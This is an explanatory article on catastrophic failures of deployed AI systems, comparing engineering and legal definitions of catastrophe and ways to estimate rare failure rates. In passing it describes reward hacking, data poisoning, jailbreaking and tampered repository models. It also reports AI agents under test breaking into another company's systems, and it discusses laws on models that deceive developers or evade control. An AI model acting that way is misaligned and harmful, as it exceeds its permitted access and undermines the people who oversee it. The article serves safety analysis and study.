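# Catastrophic failures of deployed AI systems: definitions, causes, incidents and safeguards

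## Deployed AI systems and the ways they fail

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use on real tasks, together with the software, people and procedures around it. Hospitals, carmakers and public agencies use such systems. A catastrophic failure is one whose harm exceeds a stated threshold of severity, which varies across fields and laws. Good systems give the right answer nearly all the time, but they can still fail catastrophically.

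### Accuracy and harm

Suppose a hospital wants software to triage patients, which means sorting them on arrival by how urgently they need a doctor. Model A is right for 99.9% of patients and Model B for 99.5%. With 100,000 patients a year, Model A makes 100 errors and Model B makes 500, so Model A is the better choice if accuracy is all that matters.

But errors differ in severity. A mild one leaves somebody with a sprained ankle waiting an hour longer than necessary, while a severe one puts a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the back of the queue. Let a mild error count as 1 unit of harm and a severe one as 1,000.

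| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Mild errors a year | 90 | 499 |
| Severe errors a year | 10 | 1 |
| Expected harm a year, in units | 10,090 | 1,499 |

Expected harm is the number of patients times (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂), where p is the probability of each kind of error and s its severity. Model B makes five times as many errors as Model A but causes about a seventh of the expected harm. The figure of 1,000 is a judgement, and the hospital might prefer another, but Model B is better as long as a severe error counts for more than about 45 mild ones.

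Over 99% of Model A's harm comes from an error that affects one patient in 10,000. This is tail risk, the part of the total harm that comes from very unlikely and very harmful outcomes. It is easy to overlook because a trial on 1,000 patients would most likely contain no such error.

Real models tend to follow Model A's pattern because of how they learn. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce a "loss function", a single score for its errors on the training data. Unless the designers weight errors differently, a missed sepsis case adds no more to that score than any other mistake. The report adds that training also tends to lower the overall error rate by improving performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Average performance can therefore look excellent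 while worst-case performance, meaning performance on the inputs the model handles worst, is poor.

The same report compares a 5% error rate, which is an excellent result on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with software standards under which critical subsystems can have failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies doubt that statistical learning alone can ever achieve such low rates. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts mislabelled pictures and the other counts subsystem failures. Newer networks have also brought the ImageNet error below 3%, but the two rates still differ by a factor of tens of millions.

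### The system around the model

Besides Model A or Model B, the hospital's triage system includes the form where a nurse enters symptoms, the code that passes the form to the model, the cut-off score that separates urgent cases from routine ones, the screen that shows the result, the nurse who may overrule it, and the paper procedure for when the computers are down.

*Safety*, a chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, argues that neither software nor a learned model can be unsafe by itself. Harm occurs only when their output affects the world, as when a controller accelerates a car or a physician acts on a suggested radiation dose. In an example the chapter borrows from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the higher pressure makes the explosion worse. A valve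 that releases gas in time makes the tank safer, even with thinner walls. In triage, a comparable safeguard might be a rule that any patient with very low blood pressure sees a doctor at once, whatever the model's score. This prevents some severe errors without changing the model's accuracy.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement and fails to recognise pedestrians, which is dangerous but hurts nobody if the pavement is empty. Severity is how bad the harm is if a failure happens, regardless of how likely the failure is. Failure probability is the chance of a failure per unit of use, such as a mile, a flight hour or a query.

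Risk combines frequency and severity. No system is free of risk, so the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. The tolerable risk for an airliner differs from that for the same aircraft in military service.

An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of a system led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The same mistake by the model can lead to either. It is an incident if the patient with sepsis collapses in the waiting room, and a near miss if a nurse happens to notice her colour and fetches a doctor.

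Other definitions are broader. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), as quoted by the research blog beSpacific, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. These harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and damage to property or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazards" for dangers that have not yet caused harm.

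### Where failures come from

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. The National Academies trace it to three causes: gaps in the training data, training in a simulation that differs from reality, and a change in the mix of cases that makes rare ones common. Their example of a changed mix is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used on military veterans or rural patients.

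Suppose a model errs on 0.05% of younger patients and 0.55% of older ones. If one patient in ten is older, the average error rate is 0.1%, which corresponds to Model A's 99.9% accuracy. If half are older, the same model's error rate triples to 0.3%.

**A wrong objective** makes a system do what its designers specified rather than what they meant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated this as one of the main causes of accidents in machine learning. One example in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a program that had to produce a sorted list and returned an empty one, which counts as sorted.

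In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and it often does so in ways its designers did not intend. Engineers call this reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for radio coverage and so hovers near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The same text formally defines a reward as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, the one the designers had in mind. By that definition, most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

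**An error in the surrounding software** can arise without machine learning. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists ambiguous requirements, coding errors, inadequate testing and flawed development tools as faults that can enter any software project. The delivery robot may recognise every pedestrian and still hit one because of a bug in its speed controller.

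**A mistaken assumption about the human operator** is harder to spot because the operator looks like a safeguard in the design. The triage supplier may assume that a nurse checks every low-priority ranking, but a nurse with two hundred of them on a Saturday night may approve them without checking. Similarly, the National Academies report that human monitoring of robots breaks down as the tasks grow more complex and the robots more numerous.

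**An attacker's input** exploits weaknesses that ordinary use may never reveal. In 2018 researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and an image model classified it as a speed limit sign. *Safety* defines the property the model lacked. For a model f and an input x, every input x′ within a small distance ε of x should get the same answer, f(x′) = f(x). No useful model has this property for every input, since some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two answers.

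A system's average accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its reliability under attack, because attackers search for the inputs that cause errors. An error that occurs once in a million ordinary uses can then happen as often as an attacker wants.

### A catalogue of failure modes

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, after more than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years. It lists seventeen kinds of failure, both intentional and accidental. Eleven are intentional, meaning that an adversary tries to change a system's results, extract its private training data or steal the model. In one of these, poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. Researchers made 8% of the data for a drug-dosage model malicious, which changed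 the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

The six unintentional entries are reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift, natural adversarial examples (unaltered inputs that the model happens to get wrong), common corruptions such as fog or a tilted camera, and incomplete testing. Side effects are damage done on the way to a goal, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. The catalogue's entry on incomplete testing rightly points out that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more likely problem than an attacker with a carefully altered image.

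Siva Kumar and colleagues say that Microsoft changed its software development process to use the catalogue. But it is untidy as a theory of failure. They define an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That fits the vase example well, but not the foggy sign, because the classifier's output is wrong. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, objected that the list mixes ways in which a component fails with steps in its development that might cause the failure. Incomplete testing, for example, is clearly a possible cause of failure and not a way of failing. The list also has no entry for the human operator, and it includes ordinary software bugs only as weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

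Microsoft has since built a separate taxonomy for AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools rather than only producing text. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failures by whether they concern safety or security and by whether they are new to agents. Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026 after a year of attacking agents in tests, as its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes.

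### Failure and misuse

Misuse differs from failure in that the system works as built and the harm comes from the user's purpose, as when someone uses a voice generator to fake a recording of a politician. As a rough test, a system has failed if it did not do what its builders meant it to do, even if somebody deliberately provoked the failure.

The test is harder to apply to attacks. In seven of the eleven intentional failures that Siva Kumar and colleagues list, the attacker breaks none of the usual technical rules of access. The attacker sends in an image or a sentence just as any customer would. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, by talking to it. Jailbreaking, the use of special prompts to get past a language model's safeguards, is also a borderline case. The model writes fluent text as designed, for a user with bad intentions, but a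 safeguard that was part of the system has failed.

Careless use also blurs the line between misuse and system failure. A driver who relies on a driver-assistance feature to drive the car unsupervised is misusing it, but the manufacturer could have foreseen this. According to the National Academies, the car-safety standard ISO 21448 therefore covers foreseeable misuse as well as situations beyond a system's abilities. The OECD definition blurs the line further because the word "use" covers harm from systems that worked perfectly.

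The confusion matters less for the older records. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. Two of those 8 involved no malicious person, only software competing with an opponent: a video game AI that exploited a bug, and Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits. So most were accidents, at least among the cases reported by 2021. The proportion may well have changed since generative models came into wide use.

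### Two routes to catastrophe

A catastrophe can come from one rare, severe error in a single system. The system may work for years until an unusual patient or road scene exposes a weakness that testing missed, and no safeguard outside the model catches the resulting error. The risk depends on how often such errors occur, how severe they are, and whether anyone can find them beforehand.

A catastrophic failure can also come from a fault that many systems share or pass on. Suppose two hundred hospitals buy the same triage model and an update makes it misread one common symptom. Each hospital's error might be tolerable alone, but these all happen on the same morning, and the nearby hospitals that would normally take the overflow have the same problem. Machine learning systems often share parts, because developers adapt one large pre-trained model, called a foundation model, to many tasks. Siva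 Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which someone tampers with a model in a public repository, and every developer who downloads it gets the compromised version. They cite research on one such repository that found a model whose digital fingerprint did not match the published one, and 22 more with no fingerprint to check.

Faults can also spread between systems that have no part in common. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that a problem in one quickly spreads to others. His critics point to organisations that have run such systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy report one attempt to reconcile the two views, based on the point that an inevitable accident may take longer to happen than the system is due to operate.

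## Definitions of a catastrophic failure

The thresholds for calling a failure catastrophic vary widely. If an AI triage model puts a patient with sepsis at the back of the queue and she dies, the failure is catastrophic under the US military's definition, for which one death is enough. On the scale that aircraft makers use, it ranks one grade below catastrophic. California's law on advanced AI sets the threshold at more than 50 victims.

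Definitions of catastrophic failure differ largely because they serve different purposes. Engineers grade possible failures in advance to decide how much work to put into preventing them. Lawmakers need a threshold at which a legal duty begins, and machine-learning researchers need a label they can train a model on.

### Aviation and military scales

Aircraft makers grade each possible failure by its effect on the aircraft and on people. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out five grades. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure must be.

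| Grade | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
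| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

"Multiple" means two or more, so a failure that kills one passenger is classed as hazardous and one that kills two is classed as catastrophic. A failure that prevents the crew from safely continuing the flight and landing normally also counts as catastrophic.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

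(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The hundred was assumed for convenience because analysing the combined probability of every hazard was impractical. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion flight hours.

A low calculated probability is not enough to satisfy the rule. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may have catastrophic results, and a group of failures counts as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. The FAA also rejects a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen. On the same principle, a vehicle that crashes whenever one neural network misreads the road would be unacceptable even if it rarely crashed.

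The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, has to cover everything from software to explosives. Its scale therefore includes money and the environment. A hazard is catastrophic if it could result in any of the following:

- a death or a permanent total disability
- a significant and irreversible environmental impact
- a monetary loss of $10 million or more

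The next category, "critical", covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental impact, and losses from $1 million up to $10 million. "Marginal" and "negligible" rank below it.

The standard combines severity with probability in a matrix. A catastrophic hazard is a "high" risk if it is likely to occur during an item's life, "serious" if it is unlikely but possible, and "medium" if it is improbable, which generally means a chance below one in a million. Engineers can remove it from the matrix only by eliminating the hazard, and training, warnings and protective equipment don't count as elimination. The military requires an official with the right authority to accept the remaining risk, whereas aviation sets a ceiling on risk. The Department reissued the standard in September 2023 with a change on civilian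 harm, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence-industry association.

### The OECD's ladder

The OECD reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before it drafted its own terms. Above AI hazards, which include near misses, and AI incidents, its paper places two more severe levels:

- A **serious AI incident** has led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights or of laws that protect them, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
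- An **AI disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

The OECD's severity scale has no numerical thresholds. The OECD says seriousness depends heavily on context and leaves each jurisdiction to define it. It took its wording for disasters from the United Nations and the Red Cross, which use it for floods and earthquakes. If a patient dies of sepsis because an AI system misjudged their condition, that is a serious incident. If a faulty update to the system makes two hundred hospitals misjudge patients on the same morning, and the region runs out of intensive-care beds, that may be a disaster.

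The ladder also covers a much broader range of harms than engineering does. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial losses. Hate speech and disinformation can count as breaches of fundamental rights.

### Three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

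- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

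The list of conduct excludes most ordinary accidents. If a frontier model ran a chemical plant and killed 60 people by misreading a gauge, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but the mistake would be neither murder nor an escape from control. This is odd, because the legislature named "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk in its findings. The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and it does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

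SB 53 also defines a second term, "critical safety incident", with lower thresholds. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes deception that a model uses to subvert its developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

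New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold at "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm summarises California's threshold as 50 or more deaths, omitting the serious injuries that California's law also counts. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the New York bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that some key definitions now match California's. The law firm Davis Polk describes both laws as using "catastrophic risk" thresholds and critical safety incidents.

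The EU's AI Act has two relevant terms, neither of which specifies a number of casualties. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD modelled its own definition on a draft of this one but included only serious violations of rights, whereas the Act includes any infringement of those obligations.

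In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The risk is that a model will significantly affect the EU market, through either its reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and that these effects can spread at scale through the businesses that build on it. Systemic risk is therefore closer to a fault shared by two hundred hospitals than to one patient's death. Because it is a property of a model, an accident can be classified as a serious incident but not as a systemic risk.

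### A yes-or-no test in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often classify each outcome as catastrophic or not, instead of rating it on a scale. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took this approach early on in his 2016 blog post *Learning with Catastrophes*, which defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that a system's designers are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

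In his set-up, a system acts in a series of episodes, and each episode leaves a transcript of what the system observed and did. During training, the developers can show any transcript, real or invented, to an overseer, who marks it as catastrophic or acceptable. In use, there is no time to consult the overseer, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. The system's performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it earns if there is none.

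The overseer should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably have been expected to handle. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA does not require makers to consider a single failure combined with weather or operating conditions that are themselves extremely remote.

"Not even once" is a demanding standard for a widely used system. If each use has an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance over a million uses is about 63%. For that chance to be 1%, p would have to be about one in a hundred million.

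The test suits training because people can label examples and a program can count them, but it doesn't measure severity. A system that fails once in a million uses gets the same score whether that failure kills one person or two hundred. The label also depends entirely on the overseer, who may be wrong or may share the designers' blind spots.

### Five events

Five events show how far the definitions diverge:

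- In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
- In the same year Lion Air lost a Boeing 737 MAX with 189 people aboard after a faulty sensor reading triggered its flight-control software.
- In 2012 faulty trading software cost the broker Knight Capital about $460 million in under an hour.
- Over several years the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring model, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud.
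- In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The table applies each definition as if the system involved fell within its scope. In fact, the first four events did not involve a frontier model, and the aircraft's and the broker's software did not learn from data.

| | Tempe | Airliner | Knight Capital | Dutch benefits | Hugging Face |
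|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA scale | Hazardous | Catastrophic | No safety effect | No safety effect | No safety effect |
| Department of Defense scale | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on what it could have caused |
| OECD ladder | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident, perhaps a disaster | At least an incident |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | No: one death | Probably not: no listed conduct | No: under $1 billion | No: not a single incident | No: listed conduct, too little harm |
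| EU AI Act, serious incident | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Yes-or-no test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to apply | Yes |

The Tempe crash killed one pedestrian, so it counts as catastrophic on the military scale, which requires one death, but not on the aviation scale, which requires at least two. Aviation engineers have reason to reserve the top grade for accidents that kill more than one person, since an airliner crash can kill hundreds. A car company that used the aviation scale would hardly ever give a pedestrian accident the top grade.

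The airliner is the easiest case to classify under every definition except California's. The 189 deaths are well over California's threshold, but the software did nothing on the state's list of conduct. A lawyer might argue that the software evaded its users' control, which is on the list, because it kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts. That wording seems to fit a model that escapes supervision much better than one that acts on a bad sensor reading.

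Definitions differ on whether **Knight Capital**'s $460 million trading loss counts. The loss was 46 times the Department of Defense's $10 million threshold, but the department defines monetary loss as the cost of repairs, replacement, clean-up, injuries and environmental liabilities, together with fines, and does not list trading losses. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which on a literal reading might pass the threshold by itself. The OECD's definition covers the trading loss because it treats financial harm as harm to property. The EU's text refers only to "serious harm to property", and it is unclear whether a broker's bad trades qualify.

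The Dutch benefits scandal rates very low on the engineering scales because wrongful debt is neither an injury nor a repair cost. It meets the OECD and EU definitions because it violated people's rights. It is debatable whether it was also a disaster, since the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021 but the country kept functioning. The yes-or-no test works badly here because an overseer who looked at one family's risk score would see an ordinary administrative decision.

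**The Hugging Face intrusion** involved the kind of conduct California's legislature had in mind, but no known deaths or injuries and no known loss near $1 billion. It might still be a critical safety incident if the agents deceived OpenAI, though that would also depend on what the test was designed to provoke. An overseer applying the yes-or-no test could mark it as catastrophic without waiting for any harm, because breaking into another company's systems was itself unacceptable. The results for all five events are the same under New York's law as under California's, whether New York's threshold is 100 victims or 50.

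### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it goes out of date, and different parts of government use different ones. The Department of Defense raised its dollar figures when it revised its standard in 2012. Its threshold for a catastrophe is $10 million in damage, while the Naval Safety Command puts an accident in its top class at $2.5 million, although a single death is enough for both.

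Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to do the same for the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the findings at the start of the law do not explain where those figures came from. Together, the thresholds imply about $20 million per person, compared with $10 million in the military standard. Lawmakers may not have intended the figures as an exchange rate, but setting both thresholds determines how easily financial losses can trigger a duty compared with loss of life.

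A relative threshold, like the OECD's for disasters, compares the harm with what a community can bear. This is appealing because the same harm can be more serious for some communities than for others. A failure that closes one hospital for a week is a nuisance in a large city but an emergency on an island with no other hospital. Similarly, Knight Capital was nearly destroyed by a loss of $460 million, an amount that was trivial for the American stock market.

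But a relative threshold requires somebody to decide which community to measure and how much it can bear, and often nobody will know until afterwards. It also makes the same 189 deaths less likely to count as a disaster in a country with more hospitals and rescue services. The OECD avoids the worst of these problems by counting any death as a serious incident and using capacity to cope only to define its most severe category. The military standard sets fixed figures instead, which a programme may adapt with formal approval.

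Fixed figures seem clearly better for setting companies' duties, provided that someone reviews the figures. Relative thresholds are more useful to people who plan emergency services.

### One incident or many

The phrase "arising from a single incident" may be the most consequential part of SB 53's definition. Model A, the more accurate triage model, makes ten severe errors a year in one hospital. If one in five kills the patient, that is two deaths a year, or 400 across two hundred hospitals, more than twice the toll of the airliner. No single incident comes near 50 victims, so the deaths would never meet the threshold, even if they continued for decades.

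Those who favour counting harm that builds up over time can point to that arithmetic. The OECD explicitly allows for accumulated harm in its definitions, which cover a "series of events", and notes that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a further shock makes it collapse. A definition limited to single events would miss this gradual weakening.

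There are also good arguments for limiting the definition to single events. Two hundred deaths in one morning can overwhelm hospitals in a way that the same number over a year does not. Investigators can reconstruct a single event, while scattered deaths may be visible only in statistics, with the model's part in each one open to dispute. And if harm is added up without limit, every product in wide enough use counts as catastrophic. Every popular make of car has been involved in many deaths, and calling each make a catastrophe would not help a regulator decide which to recall.

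Dividing total harm by use answers much of this last objection. A regulator can compare deaths per million patients between two triage models without deciding whether either is a catastrophe. Aviation already does this partly, since the ceiling also applies to hazardous and major failures, and the British regulators started with a total accident rate before dividing it up. Their method also shows that risks that look negligible individually can add up. If all hundred catastrophic failure conditions were at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the combined rate would be one in ten million flight hours, and the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly that many hours in little over three years. The FAA similarly warns that several minor or major failures can add up to a hazardous or catastrophic one.

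It seems reasonable to reserve "catastrophic" for single events and to set a separate limit on accumulated harm. But SB 53 does not define "incident", so it is unclear what counts as one event. If a faulty update reaches 200 hospitals and kills one patient in each, a prosecutor could call it one incident with 200 deaths, while the developer's lawyers could call it 200 incidents with one death each. The choice determines whether the law's highest threshold applies. Grouping the deaths by their common cause seems better, since a single correction to the update would have saved all the patients, but a court may disagree.

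### Realised and potential harm

Under the military standard, a delivery robot on an empty pavement may be a catastrophic hazard, because the category depends on what a hazard "could result in". The Naval Safety Command classifies accidents by the damage and injuries that occurred, so it would put an accident involving the same robot in its top class only if the accident killed or disabled somebody or caused $2.5 million in damage.

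Designers have to work with potential harm because they are trying to prevent accidents that have not happened, but almost any fault could kill someone with enough bad luck. For example, a misspelt street name in a navigation app could send an ambulance to the wrong address. The Department of Defense rates severity and probability separately, so a far-fetched death is catastrophic in severity but lower in overall risk. The OECD requires that a hazard could "plausibly" lead to harm, and California's legislature chose "foreseeable and material". These terms exclude the ambulance case, or at least let a court exclude it, but reasonable people will disagree about many less far-fetched cases.

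Realised harm is easier to establish, and compensation usually requires it. But it is a noisy measure of safety, because a passing nurse can save the patient with sepsis no matter how bad the model is. A hospital that records only deaths will learn nothing from failures where the patient survived by luck. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore deserves more attention than its known damage suggests, though claims about what the agents could have done next need separate evidence.

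### Whether reversibility should count

A harm seems less catastrophic if people can undo it. The military standard uses reversibility only for environmental harm, where a significant impact is catastrophic if irreversible and critical if reversible. Its criterion for disability is similar, since a disability must be permanent and total to count as catastrophic. The OECD lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm, alongside severity, scale and recurrence.

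The OECD and EU definitions require a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible. Taken literally, this excludes nearly every disruption. A month-long blackout across a country would not qualify, for example, because engineers can eventually restore almost any power grid. The blackout would probably still count under the entry for death or serious harm to health, but then the separate entry for infrastructure adds little. A blackout that caused only economic damage would have to qualify as serious harm to property.

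Whether a harm can be reversed also depends on who bears it and how long they wait for a remedy. The Dutch state could repay the parents' money but could not give them back their years in debt. Knight Capital's trades were legally binding, though an exchange can sometimes cancel erroneous ones. Reversibility is therefore more useful for comparing harms of similar size than as a condition that every harm must meet to count as catastrophic. If two failures each cost $10 million and one also permanently poisons a river, that is a good reason to spend more on preventing that one.

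### How narrow the threshold should be

One reason to define catastrophic failure narrowly is to concentrate analysis on the most serious failures. Showing that a failure is extremely improbable takes a great deal of analysis, and an aircraft manufacturer that had to do it for reading lights would have less time for the flight controls. A high, numerical threshold also lets companies know in advance what the law requires. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a definition that covered every harmful error would have made that difficult. A broad definition also makes the word "catastrophe" less useful for setting priorities, because it could apply to both a broker's trading loss and a nuclear accident.

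A narrow definition can exclude failures it should help to prevent. None of the five events meets California's test for catastrophic risk, not even the one that killed 189 people. Some of these exclusions are deliberate, since other laws cover cars and aircraft. But the test's list of conduct would also exclude a similar accident caused by a frontier model, which is harder to defend. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's account of its definitions, says that complete definitions should capture all aspects of harm. A definition that counts only casualties and financial losses misses other harms, most clearly violations of rights.

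Narrow thresholds also leave few incidents to learn from. If only events with more than 50 victims count, a regulator may wait years for the first one and will then have only one case to study. This is less of a problem for the aviation scale because it has four grades below the limit of two deaths, three of them with their own ceilings. SB 53 has a rudimentary version of this in its critical safety incidents, some of which require one injury or none. A high threshold for the word "catastrophic" does little harm when there are also lower thresholds. The chemical plant is a worse problem because lowering the required number of victims would not solve it. The legislature would have to add serious accidents to the list of conduct.

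## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

Running a system many times and counting the failures works badly for estimating the probability of a rare catastrophic failure, because a long run without any failures is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a triage model gets through a trial on 1,000 patients without a severe error. Let p be the probability of a severe error per patient, and assume that errors on different patients are independent. The chance of a clean trial on n patients is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could plausibly be, set that chance to 5% and solve:

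(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

For the triage model the bound is 3 in 1,000, thirty times the severe error rate of Model A, the dangerous model. Model A would have a 90% chance of passing the trial. To bring the bound down to Model A's rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 patients and no severe errors. A single severe error among n patients would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the hospital would then need over 17,000 more patients to reach 1 in 10,000.

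The 95% means that if p were above the bound, fewer than one trial in twenty would show no failures. The chance that this model is safe may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the trial.

To show that aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has been met, the rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners in regular service would take about 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

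### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers were looking for ways to establish such low failure rates with less testing long before modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control program allowed to fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

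Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the debugging record. Each bug fix should lower the failure rate, and a "reliability growth model" projects this decline into the future. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once its programmers had removed 23 bugs. But they would have to wait about 340,000 years on average for the 23rd bug to appear.

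The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then test each version to a modest standard and calculate the system's failure rate.

The calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and experiments have contradicted that assumption. Butler and Finelli cite one in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Testing can't easily rule out such correlated failures in more reliable software. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, they fail together a thousand times as often as independence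 implies, yet a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another t hours:

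t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable would raise these figures, but that belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method has produced an ultra-reliable program every time. On their assumptions, after ten such programs the chance that the eleventh is also ultra-reliable is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it is not, far higher than one in a billion.

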